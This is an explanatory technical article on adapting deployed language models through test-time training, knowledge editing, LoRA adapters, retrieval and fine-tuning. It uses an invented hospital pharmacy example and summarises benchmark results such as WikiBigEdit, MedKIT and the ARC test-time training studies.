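# Test-time training and model editing: adapting deployed foundation models, and the unintended changes that follow

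## What changes when a deployed model is updated

Test-time training and model editing both change a language model after its release by altering its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. Test-time training briefly trains the model on the material it is given, such as a long document or a few worked examples of a task. Model editing, which many papers call knowledge editing, changes one chosen fact or behaviour and aims to leave the rest unchanged. Both depart from the usual practice, in which the weights of the released model (the base model) stay fixed while it is in use. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), a paper from ByteDance and Peking University, calls this practice "train then deploy".

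Updating a deployed model is attractive because facts change and developers cannot foresee every workplace where it will be used. But the model uses the same weights for every question, so a change made for one purpose risks disturbing unrelated answers.

In an invented example, a hospital pharmacy needs to update the model it runs on its own servers, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with 8 billion weights. The maximum daily dose of drug K has just dropped from 40 mg to 30 mg, but the model still gives the old figure. It also misreads the staff's own shorthand, in which "rv48 lvl" means "review in 48 hours, when the blood level is back". The dose limit is a single fact, whereas the shorthand is a domain, a whole way of writing with its own vocabulary and habits.

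### Weights, losses and gradient steps

A language model is a neural network that uses a text to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. The nodes are arranged in layers, and each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by its own tables of weights and passes on a new list. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, a layer has an attention part, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's numbers separately. Much of the rewriting of weights described in this field happens in the MLP.

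A loss is one number for how wrong an output is. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

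Practitioners call the step size the learning rate. Training is a very long run of such steps.

Changing all 8 billion weights takes a lot of computation and is awkward to undo, so many updates use an adapter, a small set of added weights that is trained while the base weights stay fixed. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where a layer multiplies its input by a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA multiplies the same input by two thin tables in turn, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, and adds the result to the layer's output. The thin tables hold about 131,000 weights, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in the original table. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly. While attached, though, the adapter is used in computing every answer, so the update can also change answers it wasn't meant to change.

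Domain shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) separates two forms of drift, and the pharmacy has both. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answer to each stays the same, as with the shorthand. In concept drift, the right answer changes for the same input, as it did for drug K. Software can often detect covariate shift from unlabelled text, and ordinary notes already contain much of what a model needs to learn the shorthand. Concept drift typically calls for labelled data, so someone has to provide the correct answer, such as the 30 mg for drug K.

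### Four ways to adapt a model

The least invasive way to update the model is to put text in the prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. The pharmacy could paste the new limit and a glossary above every question, or use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document store and inserts the relevant passages. The added text takes up room in the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can attend to, and the model must process it again for each request.

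Test-time training updates a model's weights while the model is in use. It can do so without labels, because each next token in a text serves as a training target. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, used a simple method. The model read a document in chunks of 128 tokens, with only the preceding 2,048 tokens in view. After scoring each chunk, Saka took one gradient step on its loss, changing only the MLP output weights in the last quarter of the layers. The weights were reset before each new document. On books of 32,000 tokens, three models with standard attention had 5 to 8 per cent lower loss than their frozen versions, although the updated weights had changed by only about 0.2 per cent of their size. Loss fell by less than 1 per cent in two hybrid models, in which most layers replace standard attention with a mechanism that already updates an internal memory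 as it reads.

The model learned vocabulary and register from those steps. When Saka cut long documents down to the short window, frozen models lost between 6 and 50 points across eight benchmarks, and training on the whole document beforehand recovered none of the loss. This suggests that the pharmacy's model may learn the shorthand from such training but may not learn the dose.

In model editing, an editor specifies a question and the answer the model should now give ("maximum daily dose of drug K", "30 mg"), then looks for a change to the weights that produces that answer. Some methods find the change by gradient steps. Others solve for it directly, with a formula that alters one or a few weight matrices, usually in the MLPs of the middle layers. The direct methods need hardly any computation, so compute is a poor measure of how much an update matters. The European Commission's guidelines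 on general-purpose AI use a threshold of one-third of the original training compute, but Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg's objection that knowledge editing can alter behaviour substantially while using almost no compute.

Ordinary fine-tuning is the oldest of the four. Someone collects examples, runs gradient steps over them before the model goes into service, checks the result and deploys it as a new version. Fine-tuning can mean training all the weights, some of the layers or only an adapter. A fine-tuning step and a test-time training step are the same operation, but they differ in when it happens, what data it uses and whether anyone checks the model before it answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, accordingly describes the old division between training and use as dissolving into "a continuum of update timescales". Choosing among the four depends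 on more than mechanism, including the damage each can do when it goes wrong.

### How long an update lasts, and what it is for

An update may last for one answer, for one session or permanently, and the method does not determine which. A sentence typed into a prompt is gone when the conversation ends, but the same sentence in the pharmacy's document store can be added to prompts for years. Most test-time training methods train for a single input or task and then reset. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) instead tested updates that persist across tasks. Their 9-billion-parameter model worked through a series of related tasks, such as 22 issues from one code repository, and in the versions that trained weights, a LoRA adapter carried over from each task to the next. They scored each task before the model learned from it, so the scores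 measured the effect of earlier tasks.

An update is temporary if it disappears after one answer or task, and persistent if it survives into later turns, sessions or users. A bad temporary update affects only that answer or task, but a bad persistent one becomes the starting point for whatever follows, and if the system keeps learning, later updates build on the damage. Afdideh and colleagues therefore distinguish permanent changes, made on a schedule or when needed, from cumulative ones, which keep adding up. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, draw a related distinction between systems that learn in context, in an external store or in their weights.

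Updates also differ in their target, which may be a task (resolving issues in one repository), a stream of text (the pharmacy's notes) or a fact (the limit for drug K). Using a method that doesn't suit the target can harm the model. Saka also tried to store facts by repeating the plain next-token step on sentences that stated them. The updated models recalled 30 per cent of the facts in a chat format, against 80 per cent when the facts were in the prompt. Their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 36 to 38 points, even though the sentences had nothing to do with arithmetic. The drop was about the same for every amount of training Saka tried.

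### Why a change spreads

A predictor with two weights is enough to show how an update on one input changes predictions for other inputs. Its prediction is the first weight times the first input number plus the second weight times the second. With weights (1, 0), it predicts 1 for the input (1, 1). If the correct answer is 3, the error (target minus prediction) is 2. For the squared loss ½(error)², the gradient with respect to the weights is minus the error times the input, which here is (−2, −2). One gradient descent step of size 0.25 adds 0.5 to each weight, giving (1.5, 0.5).

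The prediction for (1, 1) has moved from 1 to 2, halfway to the target. Two other inputs were not used in training. Each one's overlap with the trained input is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

| Input | Overlap with (1, 1) | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), trained | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0), untrained | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (1, −1), untrained | 0 | 1 | 1 |

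All three rows obey one rule:

change in prediction = step size × error × overlap of the inputs

For (1, 0), the output changes by 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5. The same product determines both the intended effect and the side effect, so the procedure does not distinguish between them, and more training enlarges both. Repeating the step until the error is gone takes the weights to (2, 1), which gives the wanted 3 on the trained input but also raises the answer for (1, 0) from 1 to 2.

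Only the weights (1, 2) give 3 on (1, 1) while keeping the output on (1, 0) at 1, and they change the output on (1, −1) from 1 to −1. The first two requirements determine both weights, so the model can't also meet a third requirement to sustain the output on (1, −1). A model with 8 billion weights can meet far more requirements, which is why targeted editing has a chance of working, but it also has far more answers to protect.

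*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives the counterpart of this rule for neural networks. After one small gradient step on one example, the change in the model's log-probabilities on another is approximately the step size times three factors: the gap between prediction and target on the trained example, the similarity of the two examples, and a correction for what the model already predicted on the other one. Similarity here is the overlap between gradients, which measures how far the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. (For the linear predictor, the gradient of the output is the input itself, so this is the same as similarity between inputs.) Ren illustrated the rule with handwritten digits, taking one deliberately large step on an image of a 4. The step also made the answer "4" more likely for an image of a 9, but hardly changed its probability for an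 image of a 0.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of whether language models follow this simple picture. Across 14 language tasks, it found that fine-tuning was often near-linear in this way when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) later found that the similarities between examples changed in overall size during fine-tuning, but their pattern stayed almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the starting pattern. So the example is a fair guide to the direction of side effects, at least over a short update.

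Training a model on a new text can change its answers to other questions in odd ways. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained older models (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama) on 1,320 peculiar texts, in most experiments one at a time. After training on a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, the model gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker, but still present, for questions on other themes, such as countries or jobs. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training batches apart, were enough to produce it.

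The best predictor of the spread was the key word's probability before the update. Words with a probability below about one in a thousand tended to leak into other answers, and words above that mostly did not. This relationship was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the weights. Sun and colleagues could not explain the mechanism, and the linear account does not fully explain it either. In PaLM 2, the leakage grew in step with memorisation of the text, as it would in the two-weight predictor, but in Gemma and Llama it did not.

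Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, suggest that the same kind of influence could explain some false answers after fine-tuning, when a model uses a fact from the answer to one question to answer another. The pharmacy's model, for example, might give the 30 mg limit for a different drug. A correction is a likely source of such errors because it trains the model on an answer that its earlier training made improbable. With the shorthand, however, the pharmacy wants the training to carry over, since learning "rv48 lvl" from fifty notes is useful only if the model can also interpret it in new ones.

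## Choosing between retrieval, test-time training, editing and fine-tuning

The pharmacy's dose limit should change only one answer, while its shorthand should carry over to new notes, so a single method is unlikely to suit both. The following six questions help narrow the choice, starting with those most likely to rule out a method.

1. Is the need a fact, a skill or a style? A fact fits in a sentence, so text in the prompt can supply it. A skill or a style usually takes many examples to convey, which favours training.
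2. How often does it change? Replacing a document takes seconds. A change to the weights calls for new tests of the whole model, so weekly changes soon become expensive.
3. Must the model reason from it? Models often learn to repeat a new rule without learning to apply it. If staff will ask about cases, the tests should consist of cases.
4. Who else uses the same weights? An edit reaches everyone who uses the model, whereas an adapter or a document store can serve one department's requests only.
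5. Must the change be reversible, and will anyone need the old version? An edit replaces the old answer. A document store can hold both versions with their dates.
6. What may each answer cost? Retrieved text adds to the cost of every request. Fine-tuning costs money once, and afterwards an answer costs about what it did before.

The old version matters in law, where courts may have to apply the rule in force at the time. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, gave 13 models either the current text or the text in force at the time. On questions about sections since repealed, the models' answers matched the court's 58 per cent of the time with the old text and 54 per cent with the current one.

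| | Cost of an update | Cost per answer | Reversibility | Inspectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Very low: add or replace a document | Higher: a search and a longer prompt each time | Easy: restore the old document | High: staff can read the store and log which passages the model received |
| Test-time training | Gradient steps for each input or task | High if the model trains before each answer; near the base model's if it keeps an adapter | Automatic if the weights reset; otherwise remove the adapter | Low: staff can log the training text but can't read off what the model learned |
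| Editing | Low in computation, but each edit needs tests for side effects | Same as the base model for direct edits; far higher for some editors with a separate memory | Restore a saved copy of the weights; removing one edit from a long series is harder | Medium: a list of edits shows the intended changes, and only tests show the rest |
| Fine-tuning | High: collect examples, train, test | Same as the base model, or slightly more with an adapter attached | Detach the adapter or return to the previous version; there is no simple way to remove one fact | Low: staff can read the training examples but not their effects |

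### WikiBigEdit: half a million real changes

Most tests of editing use a few thousand invented facts. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built a much larger one, WikiBigEdit, from real changes to Wikidata, an open database of facts. Their software compared successive snapshots from February to July 2024 to find facts that had been added or changed. A language model turned these into 506,035 question-answer pairs, grouped into eight time steps. The benchmark also includes reworded versions of these questions, questions about similar facts that had not changed, and questions that require combining two updated facts.

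The team ran the stream through five models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It compared four editors with retrieval and continued fine-tuning of a LoRA adapter. Two of the editors, ROME and its revised version R-ROME, change weights in one layer for each fact, while MEMIT spreads the changes for a batch of facts over several layers. The fourth, WISE, leaves the original weights unchanged and stores its changes in a separate memory. Retrieval stored each updated question with its answer and put the two closest matches in the prompt. In one version of the fine-tuning, the team merged the newly trained weights with the previous ones after every time step, in a ratio of one to three.

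On Llama 2, the accuracy of ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT fell to near zero within the first few hundred edits. WISE was about as accurate as retrieval for just under 500 edits, but by 10,000 edits, about 2 per cent of the stream, it was no better than the unedited model. MEMIT avoided collapse when it made 10,000 edits in a single batch, but the edited model answered fewer of the updated questions correctly than the unedited model.

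The other methods ran through the whole stream. Averaged over the five models, they answered these percentages of questions correctly:

| | Updated questions | Reworded questions | Questions joining two facts | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before updating | 45 | 43 | 40 | 45 |
| Retrieval | 97 | 84 | 49 | 54 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 53 | 47 | 37 | 38 |
| LoRA with merging | 63 | 58 | 47 | 56 |

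The 97 per cent overstates how well retrieval works, because the store contained the test questions word for word. The 84 per cent on reworded questions is a fairer figure, and still far ahead of the other methods. Retrieval roughly doubled the computing time per answer. It also struggled with questions that join two facts. The search found both facts only 10 per cent of the time, because such questions don't name the intermediate one. Among methods that add almost no computing time per answer, plain LoRA did well for about 100,000 updates and then declined, while the merged version stayed steady to the end.

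Editors have improved since, but the ranking has not changed. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) again found that a simple retrieval baseline outperformed every weight-editing method it tested. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) introduces a more robust editor and reports that most existing editors performed poorly by 6,000 edits.

The ranking of methods can depend on how researchers score an answer, so it helps to check this before comparing published results. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, made 16 edits at a time in GPT-J, an older model, using a standard set of invented facts. MEMIT came first, with 87 per cent, when the new answer only had to become more probable than the old one. When the model had to write the answer out, MEMIT scored 46 per cent, below the 51 per cent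 achieved by placing the facts in the prompt.

### Editing in medicine and law

Retrieval does less well when the store holds technical documents instead of ready-made answers. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a partly overlapping team, uses cancer trials that compare two treatments. Each update states whether one treatment is superior to, inferior to or no different from the other for a particular condition. The team compared 12 methods by giving five models, with 4 or 8 billion weights, 283 of these results in 48 weekly batches. All the results date from 2025 or later.

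Keyword retrieval over research abstracts raised accuracy by only 11 percentage points on the updated questions and did not raise it on reworded ones. The best fine-tuning method, which trained a LoRA adapter while replaying stored examples from earlier weeks, raised accuracy by 64 points on the updated questions, 51 on reworded ones and 27 when the question named the treatments in reverse order. Some of this gain was later lost. In a separate check, the method gained 51 points on fresh updates and 30 on older ones.

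Much of retrieval's trouble came from the search, which placed the right abstract among the top three results for 40 per cent of the updated questions. It never found the right abstract for open requests to recommend a treatment, which don't name the drugs. None of the 12 methods improved these recommendations appreciably, but when Thede and colleagues put the right abstract in the prompt, scores rose by about 40 points on a 100-point scale. So fine-tuning was better for answering the question the model had trained on, but the model used the result better when the abstract was in its prompt.

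Direct editing did worst. MEMIT gained 21 points on the updated questions but lost 27 on neighbouring facts about cancer. AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts each edit to disturb stored knowledge less, lowered accuracy even on the facts it was meant to update.

AlphaEdit did better in an earlier medical study. *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) took medical exam questions that a model got wrong and edited in the right answers, using six methods on three models of 3 to 8 billion weights. After a single edit, most combinations got fewer than half of the edited questions right, although papers on general facts had reported over 90 per cent. With AlphaEdit, the 8-billion Llama model correctly answered 44 to 48 per cent of the edited questions and about 32 per cent of new clinical scenarios that depended on the same facts. It also kept 76 to 87 per cent of the answers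 it had previously got right. After 100 successive edits, MEMIT had reduced that model's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 78 per cent to zero, while AlphaEdit had reduced it by about one point. The two studies differ in models, questions and number of edits, so a hospital can't assume that AlphaEdit will work as well on its own facts as it did in this one.

The clearest example of models learning to recite new information without learning to apply it comes from law. *LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) used 180 articles of Chinese criminal and civil law that annotators from law schools had altered, each with a multiple-choice case whose answer depended on the alteration. Full fine-tuning taught three of the four models tested, all now old, to recite between 77 and 94 per cent of the altered articles word for word. On the cases, those three scored 40 to 44 per cent, compared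 with 37 to 42 per cent before any update. They reached 44 to 64 per cent with the correct article in the prompt, but when keyword search had to find the article, they did little or no better than the unmodified models. ROME left three of the four models unable to give usable answers.

### The case for changing weights

Researchers who work on editing object that retrieval is only as good as its search, is limited by the context window, and makes the system slower and more complicated (*From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, 2026). The results from medicine and law support the objection about search. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) adds that retrieval limits how much of a collection can inform any one answer. In its experiments on collections of up to 99 documents, adapters trained on the documents and used with no document text in the prompt beat keyword retrieval. The study was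 small, with one training run per setting and a scoring method that partly rewarded style, so it shows little more than that the approach can work.

How much money moving facts into the weights saves per answer depends on the method it replaces. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) measured costs on two small commercial models. Putting whole documents in the prompt took about 248,000 input tokens and 12 cents per answer, while keyword retrieval took 8,600 tokens and half a cent. At a thousand questions a day, that is about $118 a day for whole documents and $5 for retrieval. Moving the facts into the weights can save only part of that remaining $5, though this may still justify the training for a service with millions of requests. Some editors, however, make the model slower and therefore more expensive to run. In the *MedKIT* experiments of Thede and colleagues, three editors with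 separate memories, including WISE, did not work with the fast serving software that the other methods could use. They took 100 to 500 seconds to answer a set of test questions, compared with 2 to 10 seconds for the other methods.

An adapter can also store only a limited amount of information. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on an invented phone book of 64,000 tokens. One large adapter ran out of capacity, while several small ones with the same total number of weights stayed accurate as long as the right one was always active. On questions about research papers, when software chose the adapter by comparing texts, accuracy dropped sharply, sometimes below that of a single adapter trained on everything. A collection of adapters therefore has the same search problem as a collection of documents, and the paper recommends adapters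 as a complement to retrieval. Even *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), which trains a network to turn a document into an adapter almost instantly, treats the accuracy of the model with the full text in its prompt as the upper bound.

The argument for training is stronger for skills, because there may be no relevant text to retrieve. Nobody has written down every habit of the pharmacy's staff, but a model can pick up vocabulary and register from their notes, as Saka's experiments suggest. Training on a few worked examples can also help more than putting the same examples in the prompt.

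### The pharmacy's choice

Retrieval suits the limit for drug K because the limit is a fact that may change again, and staff will reason from it, for instance when they ask whether a patient may stay on 20 mg twice a day. Other wards also use the same model, and an auditor may need to know which limit applied last month. Search is easy because the question names the drug, and a simple program can insert the current entry whenever "drug K" appears. The pharmacy should still test whether the model follows the 30 mg limit in the prompt rather than the 40 mg limit in its weights.

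The retrieval store should contain the official drug label. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) lists warnings that appear on labels but in neither Wikipedia nor PubMed, the index of medical research. In one test, three models with 7 to 8 billion weights had to identify when patients should not take the migraine drug sumatriptan. All three chose the wrong heart disease when given a page of ordinary prose about the drug, but answered correctly when given the label page.

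Reading the pharmacy's shorthand is a skill, and the shorthand changes slowly. A glossary in the prompt is the simplest thing to try, and if it works, no training is needed. If the notes vary too much for a glossary, a LoRA adapter is the better choice. It would be fine-tuned on notes paired with plain-language versions and attached only to the pharmacy's requests. Test-time training with a reset would relearn the same abbreviations for every note, and a short note offers little to learn from. Test-time training would suit a long document in unfamiliar language that arrives with no time to prepare examples.

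Keeping the dose out of the weights also protects it from the shorthand training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later fine-tuning usually weakened earlier edits, even when the new training data was unrelated to the edited facts.

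## Training on the prompt or on a few examples before answering

Suppose a patient transfers to the pharmacy's hospital with a 60-page file in another hospital's shorthand, and nobody has time to pair the notes with plain-language versions. The pharmacy could temporarily update the model by training it on the file just before asking a question about it.

### The procedure

A temporary update takes six steps.

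1. Build the training data. They can come from the input itself, from worked examples supplied with it or from related text that a search finds. Data close to the question help most, but a model quickly memorises a handful of examples, so most methods also reorder or transform them.
2. Choose the loss. If the data include correct answers, the model can train on those. If they are plain text, the usual choice is the next-token loss.
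3. Choose which weights may change. An adapter takes little memory, limits how far the model can move and comes off cleanly.
4. Set the step size and the number of steps. Together they determine how far the weights travel. Few steps keep the delay short and leave less room for memorising.
5. Answer with the updated model. The examples or the document should normally stay in the prompt, since in Saka's experiments training on a document did not make up for removing it.
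6. Restore the base weights, by detaching the adapter or reloading a saved copy. Otherwise the next question goes to a model that has specialised in this one.

### From rotated photographs to retrieved text

The name "test-time training" comes from work on images. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a network whose lower layers fed two branches, one that classified the object in a photograph and one that predicted whether software had rotated the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The second task needs no human labels because the software records the angle it applies. For each new photograph, the network took ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, classified the object and then discarded the update. On video frames from seven categories, accuracy rose from 42.4 to 45.2 per cent. Most of the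 gain came from dogs and ships. Accuracy did not improve for aeroplanes, whose angle is a less meaningful clue.

The team also worked out that such an update should help roughly when the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions. This is the same overlap rule as in the two-weight predictor, with the rotation task as the trained input and object recognition as the untrained one. Here, the model is trained on the rotation task only for the side effect on object recognition.

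*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) dropped the second task and trained the network to be more confident in its predictions. The loss was the entropy of the prediction, −Σ p log p over the possible classes, which is high when the probabilities are spread out and zero when one class has all of them. With a single image, the network can reach zero by giving all the probability to the class it already favours, even if that class is wrong. Tent therefore averages the loss over a batch of images and changes only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, which are less than 1 per cent of the weights. On photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, it cut the error rate to 44.0 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for updating the normalisation statistics alone. But when a network trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3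 to 79.8 per cent. Most of the network's predictions were wrong before adaptation, so they were a poor signal to train on.

Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, used search to apply the idea to language models. For each test text, their system found the 50 most similar passages among 210 million, took one gradient step on each, then reset the weights. The loss of a small GPT-2 model fell by about 20 per cent across 22 collections of text, and most of that gain came from the first 20 passages. Starting with the nearest passage worked much better than ending with it. Putting the passages in the prompt instead helped little, though these old models had short context windows and no training in using retrieved text.

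GPT-2's loss on computer code, which it had hardly seen in training, fell by more than 60 per cent. GPT-Neo, a larger model that had already trained on all 22 collections, also improved, though by less, and new information can't fully explain that improvement.

### An adapter for each puzzle

The best-known results for language models come from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024), which tested the method on a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, in which one hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver is then given the first grid of a new pair and has two attempts to produce the second grid exactly.

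Before any test-time training, the team fine-tuned a Llama model on synthetic puzzles. For each test puzzle it then proceeded as follows.

- It held out each example pair in turn. A puzzle with four pairs becomes four practice puzzles, each with three demonstrations and one question whose answer is known.
- It multiplied these by rotating and mirroring the grids, swapping colours and shuffling the order, up to 250 practice puzzles. A rotated puzzle still has a consistent rule, so the answers stay correct.
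- It trained a new LoRA adapter with two passes over this set. The loss covered the answer to the held-out question and the outputs of the demonstrations from the second one on, because nobody can infer the rule before seeing one example.
- It posed the real puzzle in several rotated and mirrored versions, turned the answers back and took a vote.
- It started the next puzzle from the fine-tuned model, with a fresh adapter.

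With an 8-billion-weight model, accuracy on the 400 public validation puzzles rose from 18.3 to 47.1 per cent, though part of that rise came from voting, which the baseline did not use. The same procedure reached 53.0 per cent when applied to a stronger fine-tuned model from another group. An ensemble with a system that writes programs reached about 62 per cent, close to the human average of 60.2, but scored only 47.5 per cent on a partly hidden set of puzzles. These results date from 2024 and cover the first version of ARC, and the paper's own comparison lists a higher score, 82.8 per cent, for OpenAI's o3. The paper is useful today for its ablations, in which the team removed one part of the method at a time, using a 1-billion-weight model and 80 puzzles.

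| Version | Puzzles solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| No loss on the demonstrations' outputs | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Single pairs, with no demonstrations in the prompt | 18 |
| No rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies | 13 |

The training data mattered more than the loss. Transformed copies made the largest difference, followed by the format of the data. The model did better when trained to infer a rule from demonstrations, as it would have to at test time, than when trained on isolated pairs.

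Few real tasks allow such transformations, so the team's second test, on BIG-Bench Hard, is closer to ordinary use. The benchmark has 27 language and reasoning tasks, and the model received ten worked examples of each. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 50.5 per cent with the examples only in the prompt, and 57.8 per cent after training on reshuffled, held-out versions of the same ten examples. Training on isolated question-answer pairs gave 51.5 per cent. Tasks with a strict formal pattern, such as closing brackets in the right order, gained most. Sharing one adapter across tasks hurt performance on ARC but helped here, probably because the written instructions make the tasks easy to tell apart and several of them resemble each other.

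The method is slow. Training and answering took about 12 hours for 100 ARC puzzles on one A100 GPU, or about seven minutes per puzzle.

### Learning a domain from unlabelled questions

The patient's file contains no worked examples, only text. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, present a method for this case, TLM, which trains a model on the questions of a domain without their answers. It aims to lower the model's perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

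perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token given the tokens before it))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

By the overlap rule, training a model to predict a question better should also improve its answer when the gradients for the question and for its correct answer overlap positively. Hu and colleagues measured this overlap in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 400 batches of question-answer pairs and found that it was positive or zero in 98.75 per cent of the batches.

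TLM also selects what to train on. With P for the perplexity of a text, each text gets this weight:

weight = 0.1 × P / 20.1 if P is above 20.1, and 0 otherwise

The threshold is e³, or about 20, so the method skips a note with a perplexity of 15, gives one of 40 a weight of 0.2 and gives one of 80 a weight of 0.4. It then multiplies this weight by the perplexity, whose gradient also grows in proportion to P. Doubling the perplexity therefore quadruples the influence of a given change in the average loss, before any rescaling by the optimiser. In the pharmacy, this would direct the training to notes full of "rv48 lvl" and skip those in plain English. It would also favour garbled scans, because the rule cannot distinguish unfamiliar language from noise.

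The team trained one adapter on 5,000 questions from each domain and then had the model answer those same questions. The scores below are for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and measure word overlap with a reference answer (ROUGE) on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Domain | Base model | Tent's entropy loss | TLM without weighting | TLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.078 | 0.319 | 0.321 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.126 | 0.132 |
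| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.011 | 0.233 | 0.237 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.037 | 0.322 | 0.324 |

Hu and colleagues report gains of at least 20 per cent over the original models. Most of the 16 combinations of model and domain gain that much, but two gain nearer 16 per cent. Nearly all of the gain comes from training on the questions without weighting. The weighting adds 0.6 to 5.1 per cent, so a first attempt can leave it out.

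Word overlap is a weak measure for a medical or legal user, because a model can raise it by matching the wording and length of the reference answers without giving more accurate answers. The appendix to *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* reports a possible case on geography, where a 3-billion-parameter model's score on ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, rose by a fifth while its score on BLEURT, a trained measure of how well a sentence matches the reference in meaning, fell slightly. The larger models improved on both.

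The main results also depend on having all the questions in advance. When the questions arrived one after another and the model updated once every hundred questions, the gains in medicine and finance shrank to about 5 or 6 per cent, though the gain in agriculture surprisingly grew.

### Agents that train during a task

An AI agent working through a long series of actions can train on its own record of the task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, tried this at the video company Kuaishou with a method named aTTT. After every five actions, the agent trains an adapter for two gradient steps on a recent piece of the record: its own last message, the environment's last reply or a short progress summary. The adapter is kept until the task ends.

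Training on one's own output carries a particular danger. An agent that is stuck keeps writing the same thing, trains on it and becomes more likely to write it again. To weaken this loop, aTTT counts how often each three-token sequence has occurred in earlier updates and reduces the loss on repeated ones:

token weight = 1 / (1 + number of earlier occurrences), but at least 0.05

A sequence seen once before gets half weight and one seen three times gets a quarter, but a new object or error message inside a familiar sentence keeps its full weight. In failed tasks, unfiltered training moved the model's predictions far from the base model's, with a divergence above 2.0. With the filter, the divergence stayed below 0.5.

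On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 50.7 per cent of the time without training, 53.1 per cent with unfiltered training on its own messages and 55.7 per cent with aTTT. On software issues from SWE-bench Lite, a 27-billion-parameter model improved from 57.8 to 62.7 per cent. The best source of training text differed between models, and the researchers found it only by trying all three, so a new user should expect somewhat smaller gains. A run took 1.9 times as long as one without training. A 4-billion-parameter model that almost never succeeded at the household tasks stayed below 6 per cent, which fits the team's view that the updates keep an agent on task but teach it little that is new.

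In this experiment, training on the progress summaries gave 54.3 per cent, against 49.3 per cent for adding them to the prompt. Mirtaheri and colleagues, using a model of the same size on their series of related tasks, found that most of the gain came from the prompt. Keeping transcripts of earlier attempts in the prompt raised success from 28.8 to 49.4 per cent, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised it only to 51.6. The results probably differ because a progress summary repeats what is already in the agent's prompt, whereas a transcript of an earlier task adds new information.

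In those experiments, agents with transcripts in the prompt often skipped inspecting the current task and checking their work. Updating the weights with reinforcement learning restored much of that checking.

### Why ordinary inputs benefit too

Extra training understandably helps with shorthand and strange puzzles, which differ from what a model has trained on. It is harder to explain why it also helped GPT-Neo on the kind of text it was trained on. *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) proposes that even large models are too small to represent everything they have to. The weights of such a model are a compromise, like those of the two-weight predictor, which could not meet three requirements at once. Test-time training can drop the requirements that don't matter for the current question, so that the model meets the remaining ones better.

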